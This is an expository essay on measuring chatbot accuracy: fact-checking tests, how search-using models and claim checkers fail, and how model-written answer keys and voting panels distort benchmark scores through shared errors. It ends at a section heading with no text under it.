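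Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Two of the three models did belong to an older generation. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles debunking the claims were already online, so the check resembles Full Fact's second round and provides little evidence about the first.

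Another test published that August had much better results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports on a test using questions that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, developed from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

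This can be consistent with Full Fact's findings. NPR and NewsGuard started from narratives already known to be false, so corrections were probably available online, while Full Fact first asked its questions before publishing its own corrections. Both results would follow if chatbots are good at finding published corrections but much worse at recognising new falsehoods. Chatbots corrected many of their errors in Full Fact's second round, which fits this explanation, but some errors persisted, so a published correction is not always enough.

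### Why the error rates cannot be compared

Most tests of this kind produce a headline percentage, and these percentages vary widely. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance of a flawed answer to a question about the US midterm elections. The company had experts judge 12,542 answers from four chatbots on many subjects, and counted an answer as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) adds that nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error, so more than half of the election answers were counted as flawed only for their partisan lean or sourcing.

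In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) reports that the British firm Saturn asked 18 models 121 financial questions, five times each. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. On average, the models failed 57% of the time. Randall does not say who wrote the reference answers, which matters because Saturn supplies AI to financial advisers and has an interest in how its free competitors perform.

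| Test in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | A factual error, partisan lean or bad choice of source | 90% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Saturn, financial questions | Anything required missing or wrong | 57% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
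| Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Over half of Saturn's failures were omissions or other incomplete answers, and without them the failure rate would have been roughly 25%. Only 6.1% of the failures involved an invented rule, which is about 3.5% of all answers. The table therefore doesn't show that chatbots know four times as much about voting as about money.

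An all-or-nothing rule also becomes harsher as the list of requirements grows. If an answer needs eight points and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A marker who gives credit for each point would score the same model at 90% on average. Both scores are legitimate, and the stricter one may suit a tax question where missing one deadline is expensive, but the two cannot go in the same ranking.

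Strict scoring rules also favour long answers, which have more room for the required points. When the Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services, some models gave a lot of unrelated detail, but their accuracy fell when the researchers made them answer more briefly.

The choice of questions and models affects the results as much as the marking does. In Saturn's test, average accuracy was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest. The best model passed 61% of the time and the worst free one 18%, so adding a few weak models would raise the headline error rate even if the others didn't change. Results also depend on the model version and the date of the test. Comparisons are safest within one test, between models that answered the same questions at about the same time under the same rules. Readers can't compare models when a tester publishes only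 a combined figure, as NewsGuard does in its regular audits. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the practice on the grounds that all the major chatbots have the problem.

### Whose choice of questions?

A critic could object that such tests measure agreement with the fact-checkers' priorities, because Full Fact chose the 22 questions and the five criteria, and its August test covered only claims it had already decided were worth checking. Other people would choose differently. For example, Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, describes a set of 100 questions written to draw out falsehoods popular on the American left and right. All the chatbots except Grok repeated more falsehoods from the left.

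One of the questions asked what share of US households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The US Department of Agriculture puts the figure at 0.19%, and every chatbot correctly chose "less than 1%". The share of families that had trouble affording food at some point in the year is much higher, and a tester could ask about either figure to make a political point. Whether the 100 questions were equally tempting to both sides is also a matter of opinion that no official document can settle.

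The objection is therefore strong against overall scores, and strongest for civic responsibility, because people disagree about what a balanced answer looks like. It is weak against individual findings, such as the asylum payment of £8.86, which was out of date in 2026 no matter who chose to ask about it. Reporting the criteria separately would let readers accept the verdicts on accuracy and ignore those on balance.

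In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact also promises to publish its results in full, so critics can inspect its choices, drop any questions that seem unfair and count again. But chatbots can also find the published answers, so later rounds will need some new questions. Taking questions from the public, as the US voting study did, would also give fact-checkers less discretion over what to ask.

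Other journalists have chosen similar criteria. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by public broadcasters in 18 countries, has chapters on sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. This makes Full Fact's list look less arbitrary, though people in the same profession may share its blind spots. As a fact-checking charity, Full Fact also has an interest in concluding, as its August article does, that chatbots "cannot replace the role of fact checkers", but the errors it lists support that conclusion.

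A mistake by Full Fact could also spread to other people's tests. In 2024 the Reuters Institute asked chatbots whether Labour's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills, and relied on a Full Fact article to judge the replies.

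## Why should the answer of a model with search tools not count as ground truth?

Full Fact's staff worked out their reference answers themselves, which is slow. A model with search tools can look up the weekly asylum payment, open a government page and reply with a figure and a link in about a minute. The reply looks much like an entry in an answer key, but whether it is safe to use as one depends on how the model arrived at the figure and the link.

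### What can go wrong between the question and the answer

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. The answer to each question is on one government page. Each question has eight options, and a model had to pick every right option and no wrong ones. One or more options could be right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. Five people with a search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

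To find out why the models failed, Liu and colleagues gave each model its failed questions again, with search turned off and the right page supplied. A model that still got the answer wrong had misread the page. If it now got the answer right, the researchers checked the record of its original search. On average, the model had not searched at all in 34.5% of failures, and had searched but never retrieved the right page in 37.6%. In most of the remaining cases, it had retrieved the page and still answered wrongly. Misreading was rare, at 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failures. The figure for missed pages may be a little high, because a model could have found the same facts on another page and then misused them.

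A model with search tools can still answer from memory, and that answer may be as old as its training data. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of the questions. An evaluator who asks such a model for a reference answer may unknowingly get one from memory. Searching every time doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on almost every question and had the lowest score, 45.5%.

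When a model searches, it tends to look for information it has already generated. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the queries of search agents, which are tool-using models that run many searches in a row. For every model, more than half of the queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. *LiveBrowseComp* then removed every document that supported the right answers from the collection, but left the search engine working. Without any tools, six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With the depleted search engine, they answered 6.2% correctly. The agents could have kept the answers they already had, but the irrelevant results led them to other answers. This matters for obscure facts, where the right page may not be online.

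A failed search can also lead a model to conclude wrongly that something doesn't exist. In an example from *SciExplore* (2026), an agent had to find mutations in a particular gene that are linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. The first page of results had no direct match, so the agent concluded that no such evidence existed and stopped searching. A person would probably have tried other search terms or a database of genetic studies.

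Agents can fail to use good results that the search engine has found. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that could inspire new research, the agents' final rankings omitted many of the relevant papers they had found. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes an agent whose search results included three of the four relevant pages. It opened none of them, went twice to a page listing the world's largest mosques, and named the wrong mosque. Even after opening the right page, an agent may not use the evidence on it. In the *LiveBrowseComp* traces, agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of finding it less than a third of the time.

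Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected 1,243 failed searches by eight openly available models and had people label the earliest decisive mistake in each.

| Earliest decisive mistake | Share of failed searches |
|---|---|
| Handled the possible answers badly, for instance by settling on one too early | 27.2% |
| Never looked where the evidence was | 22.8% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
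| Relied on a source without checking it or opening the original | 16.5% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, work or date | 11.3% |
| Gave an answer with no support in the search | 3.0% |

One person labelled each case, starting from a model's suggestions, and the team left out failures that had no single main cause, so the shares are rough. They still show that many failures came from poor judgement, not poor searching. One question was to find the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because a cube can never be the sum of two positive cubes. The agent noticed early on that 1729, a famous sum of two cubes in two ways, is not a cube. It then decided that quizzes use "cube number" loosely, and answered 1729.

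Models with search tools often make errors in the last step, citing their sources. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from expert forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they pointed to. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence in the answer distorted the page or had no basis in it. In 27.1%, the source was the wrong type for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, while Claude Haiku's figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

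A small model, GPT-4o mini, did the marking. On samples of 200 items, its agreement with the majority of three people was between 0.79 and 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is good but means the exact percentages could be somewhat wrong. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. Even so, a link in a model's answer does not prove that the page supports the answer.

### Does passing a claim through a tool justify it?

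In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (January 2026), Romanchuk and Bondar describe a mistake in how software treats such answers, which they call "semantic laundering". A weakly justified claim passes through a trusted channel, such as a tool call, and is then treated as an observation, although nobody has added any evidence. They argue that a step can strengthen a claim only if it adds a new observation or an externally validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation.

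Tools fall into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims. Many agent programs label the output of all three "tool result". Suppose an agent calls a tool named "risk assessor", which is a second language model prompted to assess risk. It returns "high risk", and the program stores this as an observation, just as it would store a thermometer reading.

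Romanchuk and Bondar's main result is a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The program treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. Statements by language models can affect how much standing the program gives to a claim.

In the proof, a model makes a claim and sends it to a tool that contains another model. By the second assumption, the second model's reply counts as an observation. By the third, that reply can raise the standing of the original claim. One model's claim is then used to certify another's, which is circular even if the second model is better. The paper presents this as a point about design and offers no experiments.

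The theorem is sound, but its conclusion comes almost entirely from its assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply to a program that labels its tools by class. The paper's view of what counts as justification matters more to an evaluator, and it goes too far in two places.

A lookup can return a wrong answer if its source is wrong or outdated. A query to Wikidata shows only what Wikidata contains, just as opening Stirling Council's outdated page showed only what the council had published. A web search is even harder to classify as an independent check, because some of the real pages it retrieves were written by a language model.

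It is also too harsh on generators. Suppose that 70% of a model's claims of a certain kind are true, and that a second model confirms 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. When the second model confirms a claim, the probability that it is true rises to

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 91%.

The confirmation is some evidence for the claim, even though no one has made a new observation of the subject. But if the second model shares all of the first one's beliefs, it confirms every claim, true or false, and the probability stays at 70%. Romanchuk and Bondar are right about this second case. In the first case, we can give the confirmation weight only because someone measured the rates of 90% and 20%, which required comparing the second model's answers with answers established in some other way.

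Courts and historians distinguish between evidence and testimony, and the same distinction applies to a model's answers. A database record or a computed value is evidence, which anyone can look up or compute again. A model's account of the record is testimony, and its value depends on how reliable the model is. For the minimum wage, the text of regulation 4 is evidence, while the sentence "Regulation 4 sets the rate at £12.71" in a chatbot's reply is testimony. One reply often contains both. If a model runs a program to add up a column of figures and then describes the total, an evaluator can keep the program, the figures and the output, and ignore the description.

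The same rule applies to people, whose answers are also testimony until they supply a source.

### How claim checkers compare with people

Claim checkers automate this kind of checking. They split a text into single claims, search for evidence on each, and use a language model to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. They are therefore also tool-using models, but with a narrow task. Several research teams have compared their verdicts with people's.

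Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people separately judge 786 claims from model-written biographies, with full access to the web. The majority verdict counted as the truth. The checker FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84%, and the team's own checker, BAFE, on 89%.

The differences come largely from where each checker searches. FActScore compares a claim with a single Wikipedia page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page was about one of the film's actors and did not mention the director. SAFE runs five Google searches per claim. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails. It did better than SAFE at about a seventh of the cost. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates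 or distracting fragments.

Whether 89% agreement is high enough depends on how often the models being checked are wrong. BAFE rated GPT-4o's 100-word biographies 94.5% accurate, which means 5.5% of claims were wrong. If BAFE's agreement with people is similar on those biographies, it gets about 11% of claims wrong, more than GPT-4o does.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 audit of VeriScore, a checker that compares each claim with ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They agreed on only 78% of the claims, so these percentages leave out many of the harder cases.

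The gap arises because the checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search finds no support for it. The "unsupported" label therefore depends partly on the quality of the search. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote at length.

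Rejecting true claims lowers scores. Suppose VeriScore accepts 60 of 100 claims and rejects 40. At the rates in the audit, about 58 of the accepted claims and 14 of the rejected ones are true, so the real accuracy would be about 72%, not 60%.

Claims in specialist reports are harder to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several claim checkers on sentences from long research reports written by AI agents, where the evidence for one sentence may be spread over a whole paper. SAFE was right 56% of the time and VeriScore 53%, with only two possible verdicts. Both often answered "unsupported" when they found no evidence. The paper's own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83% with the same underlying model.

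All these figures assume that the human verdicts are correct, but some are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 tests of fact-checking software. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and a label records whether the document supports the statement. They found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, dropped from second to fifth among nine models.

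Four language models first went through all 1,749 items, and people looked only at 344 items where at least one model had disagreed with the label and three model judges had found that model's reasoning sound. If all four models made the same mistake as the original annotator, nobody looked at the item. The true number of bad labels is therefore probably higher than the number found, and the remaining ones are likely to be those that models find most convincing.

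### Two loops between models and the web

Web sources give a tool-using model some independence, which is one reason to prefer it to a closed-book model. It can lose that independence in two ways. A model's error can get onto a web page that another model later finds and cites. A test's questions and answers can also get onto the web, where a model taking the test can find them.

One of Liang and colleagues' traces seems to show the first loop. The question, from a test of difficult web searches called BrowseComp, asked for the surname of a person described by a few biographical clues, one of them about insults on social media. The agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, searched for the clues and found a snippet from a crossword-help site offering 30 answers to a "clue" that closely followed the wording of the test question. The snippet also described the person as a South Sudanese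 economist, which the question did not. From then on the agent looked only for South Sudanese economists, and it gave the surname of one, but the reference answer is a different person.

No crossword has a clue like that. The site's software probably made the page automatically from something typed by a visitor, who was probably trying to answer the same test question. The trace does not show whether that visitor was a person or another search agent. If it was an agent, the site published one model's guess as a web page, and another model used it as evidence.

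The same example also shows the second loop. To document the failure, Liang and colleagues' paper prints the test question with the right answer, so any search agent that later takes BrowseComp and finds the paper can copy the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem. In the mildest, a search result's address contains only the name of the test or a question number. In the next, a page reveals context that narrows the search. In the worst, a page contains both the question and its answer.

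When a test's answer key leaks online, it inflates the scores of models taking the test and also makes a model with search tools unreliable for checking the key. If the key has a wrong answer, the model may find a leaked copy and report that the web confirms the answer.

### What if the model is more accurate than the annotator?

Someone who accepts all of this could still object that human annotators make mistakes too. An annotator who is paid by the question may hurry, open the first result and copy a figure from it. The models in the tests above date mostly from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably search better. If a good model is right more often than the annotator, replacing its answers with the annotator's makes the answer key less accurate.

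Huang and colleagues provide good evidence for this objection. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields and hid 143 test claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The researchers had deliberately falsified 120 of the 143, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists evidently accepted many false statements that sounded plausible. This is a poor result for experts, although the test measures how well they catch planted errors more than their everyday accuracy, because ordinary claims are less often false.

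The specialists then saw an agent's verdicts and evidence, and decided whether to change their own verdicts. In one round, the agent was right on about 73% of the test claims, better than the specialists had done alone. After reading its evidence, the specialists were right on about 80%. They changed a wrong verdict to a right one on 22.4% of the claims, rightly refused to follow the agent on another 13.3%, and were misled by it on 2.8%. After three rounds with successively better agents, they were right on 90.9%.

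An unaided person can do worse than a model, as the objection says, but that doesn't justify putting the model's answer straight into the key. In that round, the people who examined the model's evidence did better than either the model or the people alone. Huang and colleagues also had agents review each other's verdicts, which improved the verdicts too. They plan to rely mainly on agents for future updates to their test, with experts stepping in whenever the updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, in case the test drifts towards the agents' habits.

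Even if a model is right 98% of the time and the available annotators only 95%, its answers alone don't make a good answer key, because someone who doubts an entry has to be able to see why it is there. A link and the relevant passage take a minute to read, but the record of a model's search can be long and its mistakes hard to find. The failed searches in Liang and colleagues' study averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their best automatic reviewer, which used GPT-5.5, was told that each search had failed, yet it found the mistake, identified its cause and proposed an adequate repair in only 32.3% of cases.

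The key should also come out the same if someone else rebuilds it from the same evidence. An archived page stays the same, but a live search may give a different result later because the web, the search engine's ranking and the model all change. Even extracting claims from a fixed text is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

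Independence is the hardest requirement for a model to meet, because it depends on which models the answer key will be used to test. *Verified Misguidance* found that differences between companies accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, and that models that shared a search system cited similar kinds of sources. If a company's model is used to write the answer key for testing another of its models, the same bad page can therefore mislead both.

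These objections no longer apply once a person has opened the cited source and confirmed that it supports the answer, because the entry then rests on the source rather than on the model that found it. If the answer comes from a database or a calculation, the person can rerun the query or program instead. Search agents are very useful for finding sources. They can also raise doubts about existing entries, as one did with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

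The person still has to check the date, the place and how close the source is to the fact. The model may also have picked a page that supports its guess and passed over others that contradict it. For contested or obscure facts, the person should therefore run a separate search before looking at the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues built their test of public services roughly this way. Three experts chose the 576 government pages. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the questions and answers, and had to quote the words on the page that supported each answer. Two researchers separately checked each of the 4,354 items against its page, to see whether the quotation was there and whether the question had one correct answer for its jurisdiction. They threw out 5.9%.

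## What happens to a score when another model supplies the reference answers?

Many test-makers use a model's answers as the answer key without having people check them. The tested model's score then depends on both how many mistakes it makes and how many of those mistakes match the key's. Simple arithmetic shows how much the key's mistakes raise or lower the score.

### From true accuracy to measured score

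Assume that each question has one right answer and that the marking step makes no mistakes. Four numbers then determine the score. (The letters now stand for shares of questions, not for single answers.)

- *a* is the candidate's true accuracy.
- *r* is the accuracy of the key.
- *q* is the chance that the candidate is wrong on a question where the key is wrong.
- *s* is the chance that their answers coincide when both are wrong.

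The candidate earns a mark whenever its answer matches the key, which can happen in two ways. The first is that both are right. The key is wrong on 1 − *r* of the questions, and the candidate is right on 1 − *q* of those, so it gives (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) of its right answers for nothing. The rest, *a* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), earn marks. The second way is that both are wrong and give the same answer, which happens on (1 − *r*)*qs* of the questions. The measured score *m* is the sum:

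*m* = *a* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)*qs* = *a* + (1 − *r*)(*q*(1 + *s*) − 1)

The score is too high exactly when *q*(1 + *s*) is greater than 1, where *q* is the fraction of the key's wrong questions that the candidate also gets wrong, and *s* is how often the two give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If wrong answers match a third of the time, as random guesses among three wrong options would, the score is inflated only if the candidate misses more than 75% of the questions the key gets wrong. If wrong answers always match, the threshold is 50%. The score can be off by at most 1 − *r*, the key's error rate, in either direction, so a key with 3% errors can add or remove at most three percentage points.

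Suppose an answer key is 90% accurate and two models take a test of 100 questions. One is unrelated to the model that wrote the key, and its errors are independent of the key's. The other is closely related to the model that wrote the key.

| | Unrelated candidate | Relative of the key's author |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, *a* | 80% | 75% |
| Chance of being wrong when the key is wrong, *q* | 0.2 | 0.9 |
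| Chance that two wrong answers coincide, *s* | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Right answers that match the key | 72 | 74 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| Measured score, *m* | 72.7% | 82.1% |

The better model scores more than nine points lower than the other. It loses eight marks on questions it answers correctly because the answer key is wrong, and the other model is given eight marks for answers that repeat the key's mistakes.

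When a model's own answers are used as the reference, *r* equals *a*, and *q* and *s* are both 1. The formula then gives *m* = *a* + (1 − *a*) = 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy.

A model doesn't always answer a question the same way twice, so a score based on its own answer key measures how consistent it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who put the same questions to OpenAI's models 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers matched its most frequent answer, but that answer was right on only 48% of the questions. An evaluator who used GPT-4.1's most frequent answers as the key would therefore have given it about 89%.

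A more consistent model is not necessarily safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten leading models to write something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed errors from a set of clinical cases. Ten models are too few to explain the link, but the result does not support using self-agreement as a check.

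### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The example of the two candidates uses invented values of *q* and *s*, but Kim and colleagues provide good evidence about *s*. Their figure of 60% agreement between wrong answers came from 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. They also analysed 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. That test had 12,032 questions, most with ten options, so random wrong answers would have matched 12.7% of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Extra options therefore lower *s*, but by much less than they would if models guessed at random.

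Related models are more likely to give the same wrong answers. On Hugging Face, with size and accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on about 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors than other pairs, and two models with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. This is awkward for evaluators, who tend to choose one of the most accurate models to write the reference answers and are usually most interested in testing models of similar quality.

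Kim and colleagues then tested how this affects scores. They took the most accurate model from each company, which they call a judge, and marked all the other models using its answers as the key. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

The formula explains the pattern because a strong candidate has few mistakes to share with the key. If it makes fewer than half as many errors as the key, *q* must be below a half, so its score is always too low. A perfect candidate has a *q* of zero and scores *r*, the ceiling Soboroff described.

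For weaker candidates, *q* depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for this. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Dividing this by the key's error rate gives *q*. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a realistic value for *ρ*, an average of 0.46 between models from different companies on a mix of standard tests. With that correlation, a 90% accurate key and the HELM figure of 0.6 for *s*, four unrelated candidates would score as follows.

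| True accuracy | *q* | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.93 | 74.9% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 0.51 | 88.2% |
| 95% | 0.35 | 90.6% |

The order is correct, but the gap between the best and worst models has shrunk from 25 points to about 16, and the best model appears only slightly better than the one below it. If the test also included a model related to the one that wrote the key, with a true accuracy of 80% and with *q* and *s* both at 0.9, it would score 87.1%, nearly as high as the model with a true accuracy of 90%. A key written by a model thus compresses the differences between all the candidates and raises the scores of related models.

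Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer evidence is consistent with their findings, although some of it is thin. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same option 67% of the time, compared with the 31% expected from each model's tendency to favour certain letters. The figures were 71% and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each comparison uses only the 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and the result for Opus could be due to chance.

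All four models missed six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the answer key lists B but every model answered D, so the key may well be wrong.

It seems sensible to take the key from one company and the candidates from another, but this does less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 downloadable models from five families judge the same true and false statements. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, not its written answers.)

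The gain is so small because part of the overlap in the identity is *p*₁*p*₂, which depends on how often each model is wrong and not on who built it. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator learns far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking that different companies built the models. Kim and colleagues likewise advise measuring the error for each combination of models against independently established answers.

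Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a statement and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and if two models do so on the same pair, they have certainly shared an error. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to show that 11% were. The method can't detect the worse case, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their verdicts then look just like correct ones.

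### Does a vote among several models help?

An evaluator could also ask several models and record the majority answer. Suppose that three models are each 80% accurate and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If the models share all their errors, the majority is right 80% of the time and the second and third models add nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes all three have learned the same falsehood on 10% of the questions and that the rest of their errors are independent. All the questions are true-or-false, so two wrong answers always match.

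| Errors of three 80% accurate models | Majority is right | How often they are unanimous | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Half shared by all three | 86.9% | 73% | 86.2% |
| All shared | 80% | 100% | 80% |

When the models' errors are independent, a unanimous vote is excellent evidence that the answer is right. In the middle row, a unanimous answer is slightly less likely to be right than the majority answer in a split vote, which is right 88.9% of the time. This is because every falsehood that all three models have learned produces a unanimous vote, while most of their independent errors produce a split. An evaluator who accepted the unanimous answers and had people check only the split votes would miss more than three quarters of the wrong entries.

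Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how often models are right when they all agree, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

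Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more equally correlated models would never raise that number above 1/0.391, which is about 2.6. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

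The panel scored 72.0% on the main test, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. On two similar tests the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. These tests are hard for a vote because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and some have no clear answer. A panel might do better on dates and names. But the same formula gives a worse result for the forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Its three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three are worth about 1.2 independent votes. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

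Voting also fails when every model is wrong on a question, as does any other way of choosing among their answers. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, one would expect only about 2.3%, so an evaluator who measures only pairs will underestimate how often a whole panel fails together.

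A few of the 17 may be faults in the answer key or the marking program. Chen re-marked all the answers after finding that an earlier program had misread long-winded models' answers. Still, the ceiling was lower on a harder test. When Chen asked the GPQA questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single one.

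Choosing the members of a panel carefully can help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models for signs that the models were related. They took two models' replies to the same open-ended request and measured how much better file compression worked on the replies together than separately, since text with shared patterns compresses well. They then corrected for length and for the characters used.

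Models whose replies had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest. Panels of five models chosen to be as different as possible gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally able models. The more varied panels also gave slightly more correct majority answers, 72.4 against 71.6. The remaining questions produced no majority. Choosing panels this way takes little effort, needs no answer key, and removes about a tenth of the errors. Still, about one in seven of the varied panels' majority answers was wrong. Some of the tests are very hard, and an answer key with that many errors would be useless for comparing good models.

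Voting can also make the comparison between candidates less fair even as it makes the key more accurate. Take the middle row of the table again, and suppose that two new candidates are both 80% accurate. The first has learned the same falsehoods as the three panel members, while the second makes errors independent of theirs. If one panel member writes the key alone, the first candidate scores 82.2% and the second 68.0%. If the majority writes it, they score 87.6% and 72.1%. The vote raises the key's accuracy from 80% to 86.9%, but it also widens the false gap between the candidates from about 14 points to more than 15. This happens because the vote removes the panel's random errors, which lowered both candidates' scores, but keeps the shared falsehoods, which lower only the second candidate's score.

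### A key pooled from four models

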